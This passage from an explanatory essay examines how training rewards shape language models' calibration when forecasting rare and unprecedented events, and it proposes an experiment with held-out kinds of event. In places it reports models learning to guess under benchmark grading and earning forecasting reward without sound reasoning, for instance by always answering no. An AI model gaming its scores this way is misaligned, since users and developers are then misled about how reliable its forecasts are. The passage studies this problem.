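| Before training | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for answers and confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 |

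A model trained only for right answers was correct 63% of the time on the familiar task and 54% on the others. Its calibration errors were the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. The reward for confidence almost removed the calibration error on the familiar task but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

It roughly halved the error on unfamiliar tasks, but the remaining average gap of 21 percentage points is far too large for forecasting rare events. If an event's true chance were 1%, a forecast just two points too high would be three times the true value.

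### Tests that never credit "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* blames part of the problem on how researchers grade models. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average. Guessing therefore never lowers the expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers who select and train models to do well on such tests will tend to get models that guess.

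"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and "I don't know" earns 0. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1 point, from answering, so it should say "I don't know".

The argument shows how a model should answer to maximise its score, but not how much real models guess because of grading. It also applies only indirectly to forecasting, where "I don't know" is rarely a useful answer. A forecaster who knows little about a flood wall can still answer 1%, and a proper score gives credit for that. The closest equivalent in forecasting is a yes-or-no test of whether an event will happen. A model can score very well on unlikely events by always answering no, without learning to distinguish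 a 10% chance from a 0.01% chance.

### Preference training and calibration

In *preference training*, people or other models compare replies, and the developer rewards the model for producing the preferred kind. Readers may prefer a confident reply to a hesitant one even when the confidence is unjustified. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists this preference among the causes of overconfidence.

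The measurements are more mixed than that argument suggests. GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse after later training, but that result concerns the token probabilities of an old model. Damani and colleagues cite work in which preference-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. They also cite studies in which models became overconfident after reinforcement learning, and others in which reasoning training made models worse at declining unanswerable questions.

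Much of this evidence combines different kinds of training. Damani and colleagues used no human preferences in their own experiment, and their model was overconfident before they trained it. Rewarding only right answers then reduced the model's calibration error on the familiar task but increased it on the unfamiliar ones. In the Llama 3.1 comparison, post-training made long-range forecasts of growth worse, but nobody tested the parts of post-training separately. The evidence supports checking a model's calibration after every stage of training. It doesn't show that preference training always does harm, or that removing it would improve forecasts of unseen events.

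### Does the skill carry over to unprecedented events?

Training may not teach a model to forecast unprecedented events well. It rewards calibration on settled questions, and almost none of those involve an unprecedented event that happened. Any skill at forecasting such events must therefore carry over from other questions.

Training rewards calibration on settled questions if the score is proper and the algorithm doesn't distort it. But the reward for calibration below 1% is tiny with the Brier score, and it disappears below any floor set on the probabilities.

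It is mostly true that training data lacks occurrences of unprecedented events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) names the scarcity of similar events as one of the main difficulties in training forecasters. Suppose 2% of Turtel and colleagues' 7,076 training questions, or about 140, were about unprecedented events with an average chance of 1%. We would expect one or two of those events to happen. If none did, the rule of three would still allow an average chance of up to 2.1%, but the model would get the best score by assigning each event a probability of zero.

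Questions written from news articles are an exception, because the articles report surprises. But the wording can give away the surprising part. Chandak and colleagues give the example of asking in which company the American government will buy a stake of more than 5%. This assumes that the government will buy one, so the model practises naming the company rather than judging whether the purchase will happen. There are also no matching questions about surprising events that didn't happen. Most of the training answers are names of people or places, which suggests that the questions are mostly about new instances of familiar kinds of event.

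Most of the skill has to carry over to events the model has never seen, and whether it can depends on what the model learned. It might have learned a general method, such as counting opportunities, looking for similar cases and allowing for its own ignorance, which would work for such events. Or it might have learned that dramatic things don't happen. Both lead to low forecasts and good scores in training, so the reward does little to favor one over the other. Lee, Yang and colleagues similarly worry that forecasting rewards are easy to earn without sound reasoning.

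The evidence that calibration carries over beyond training comes from testing models on other subjects. OpenForecaster became better calibrated on factual and exam questions, and Damani and colleagues' model improved on six unfamiliar tasks. Ye and colleagues' model improved on a second forecasting benchmark as well as the one it had trained for.

Other results show how easily the benefit can be lost:

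- When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on yes-or-no questions, it barely improved on open-ended ones. Training only on open-ended questions didn't improve its yes-or-no forecasts either. It needed both.
- Ye and colleagues applied the OpenForecaster method to GLM-4.5-Air. The Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. They suspect that the model had learned to work with articles it was given, because it searched less than before.

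Neither failure involved an unprecedented event, and a change in the form of the answer may be harder for a model than a change in the event. But if a forecasting skill can fail to carry over from "who will win?" to "will this person win?", we shouldn't assume it carries over from elections to events without precedent. The successes also come from tests in which right answers are common. They make it plausible that training reduces general overconfidence, but not that a trained model can distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. Xu and colleagues list calibration under changed conditions as a task for future research.

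### Humility and blanket hedging

Making all of a model's forecasts less extreme is a useless way to leave room for the unprecedented. A model should raise a low probability only when the evidence behind it is weak. For example, it might assign a 0.1% chance of failure to a flood wall, based on 4,000 wall-years of records from similar walls, and 3% to a new kind of dam with no record, whereas a model that hedges every forecast would assign 3% to both.

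If those two figures are the true chances, assigning 3% to the wall lowers the expected log score by 0.026, and assigning 0.1% to the dam lowers it by 0.073. A model that can't distinguish the two cases scores better by assigning 3% to everything than 0.1% only if more than about a quarter of its questions are like the dam. In any ordinary set of questions the share is much smaller, so training teaches such a model to assign 0.1% to everything. It will learn to assign higher probabilities when the record is weak only if it can identify weak records and the training set contains enough of them for doing so to improve its score meaningfully.

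Chandak and colleagues found that when they trained OpenForecaster with only the Brier part of the reward, it answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero in about 40% of cases. An answer with a 5% chance of being right received an average reward of only 0.0025, compared with zero for "Unknown", so training did little to encourage useful guesses the model could already make. Adding the reward for accuracy raised that average to 0.0525. "Unknown" then fell to about 4% of answers, and the model became more accurate without losing calibration.

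### An experiment that could decide the matter

To test whether the skill carries over to new kinds of event, researchers could list many kinds, such as bank runs, dam failures and product recalls, and remove every question about some of them from the forecasting training, including the questions that resolved no. Then they would test the model on the removed kinds.

This only makes the events new to the forecasting training, because the model has already read about bank runs. A stricter test would use kinds of event that first happened after the training cutoff, or a model trained only on old text. Someone would have to write the questions before the outcomes were known, from a list of possible events, not from news reports. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains on a continuous stream of live questions, some of which could be used in this test.

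Researchers need to match each first occurrence with events that were about as new, as widely discussed and as plausible at the time but didn't happen. Suppose 50 of 5,000 possible events happen, and the researchers test the model on those 50 and on 200 of the other 4,950. Each of those 200 then has to count 24.75 times, or the events will look far more common than they are. If the model gives an average probability of 10% to the events that happened and 0.5% to the rest, it separates the two groups well, but its weighted average is 0.6%, below the actual rate of 1%.

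The researchers would compare the trained model with three alternatives: the same model before training, a version whose training included the held-out kinds of events, and the untrained model with all its low forecasts raised to a fixed minimum. The third comparison would show how much blanket hedging achieves on its own.

| Trained model's forecasts for held-out kinds | Its forecasts for ordinary events | Likely explanation |
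|---|---|---|
| Better than the untrained model's, with or without the floor | No worse | It learned humility that carries over |
| Better than the untrained model's, but no better than with the floor | Worse | It learned to hedge |
| Good only if training included those kinds | Better | It learned about particular kinds of event |
| No better than the untrained model's | Better | The skill doesn't carry over |

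The hardest part would be finding enough events. Even with 50 independent first occurrences, chance alone would make the measured frequency uncertain by about 28% in either direction. A sample of that size could reveal a tenfold error but not a small one. The events would also have to come from several separate periods. Researchers could refine the design in a simulated world before spending years collecting real events.
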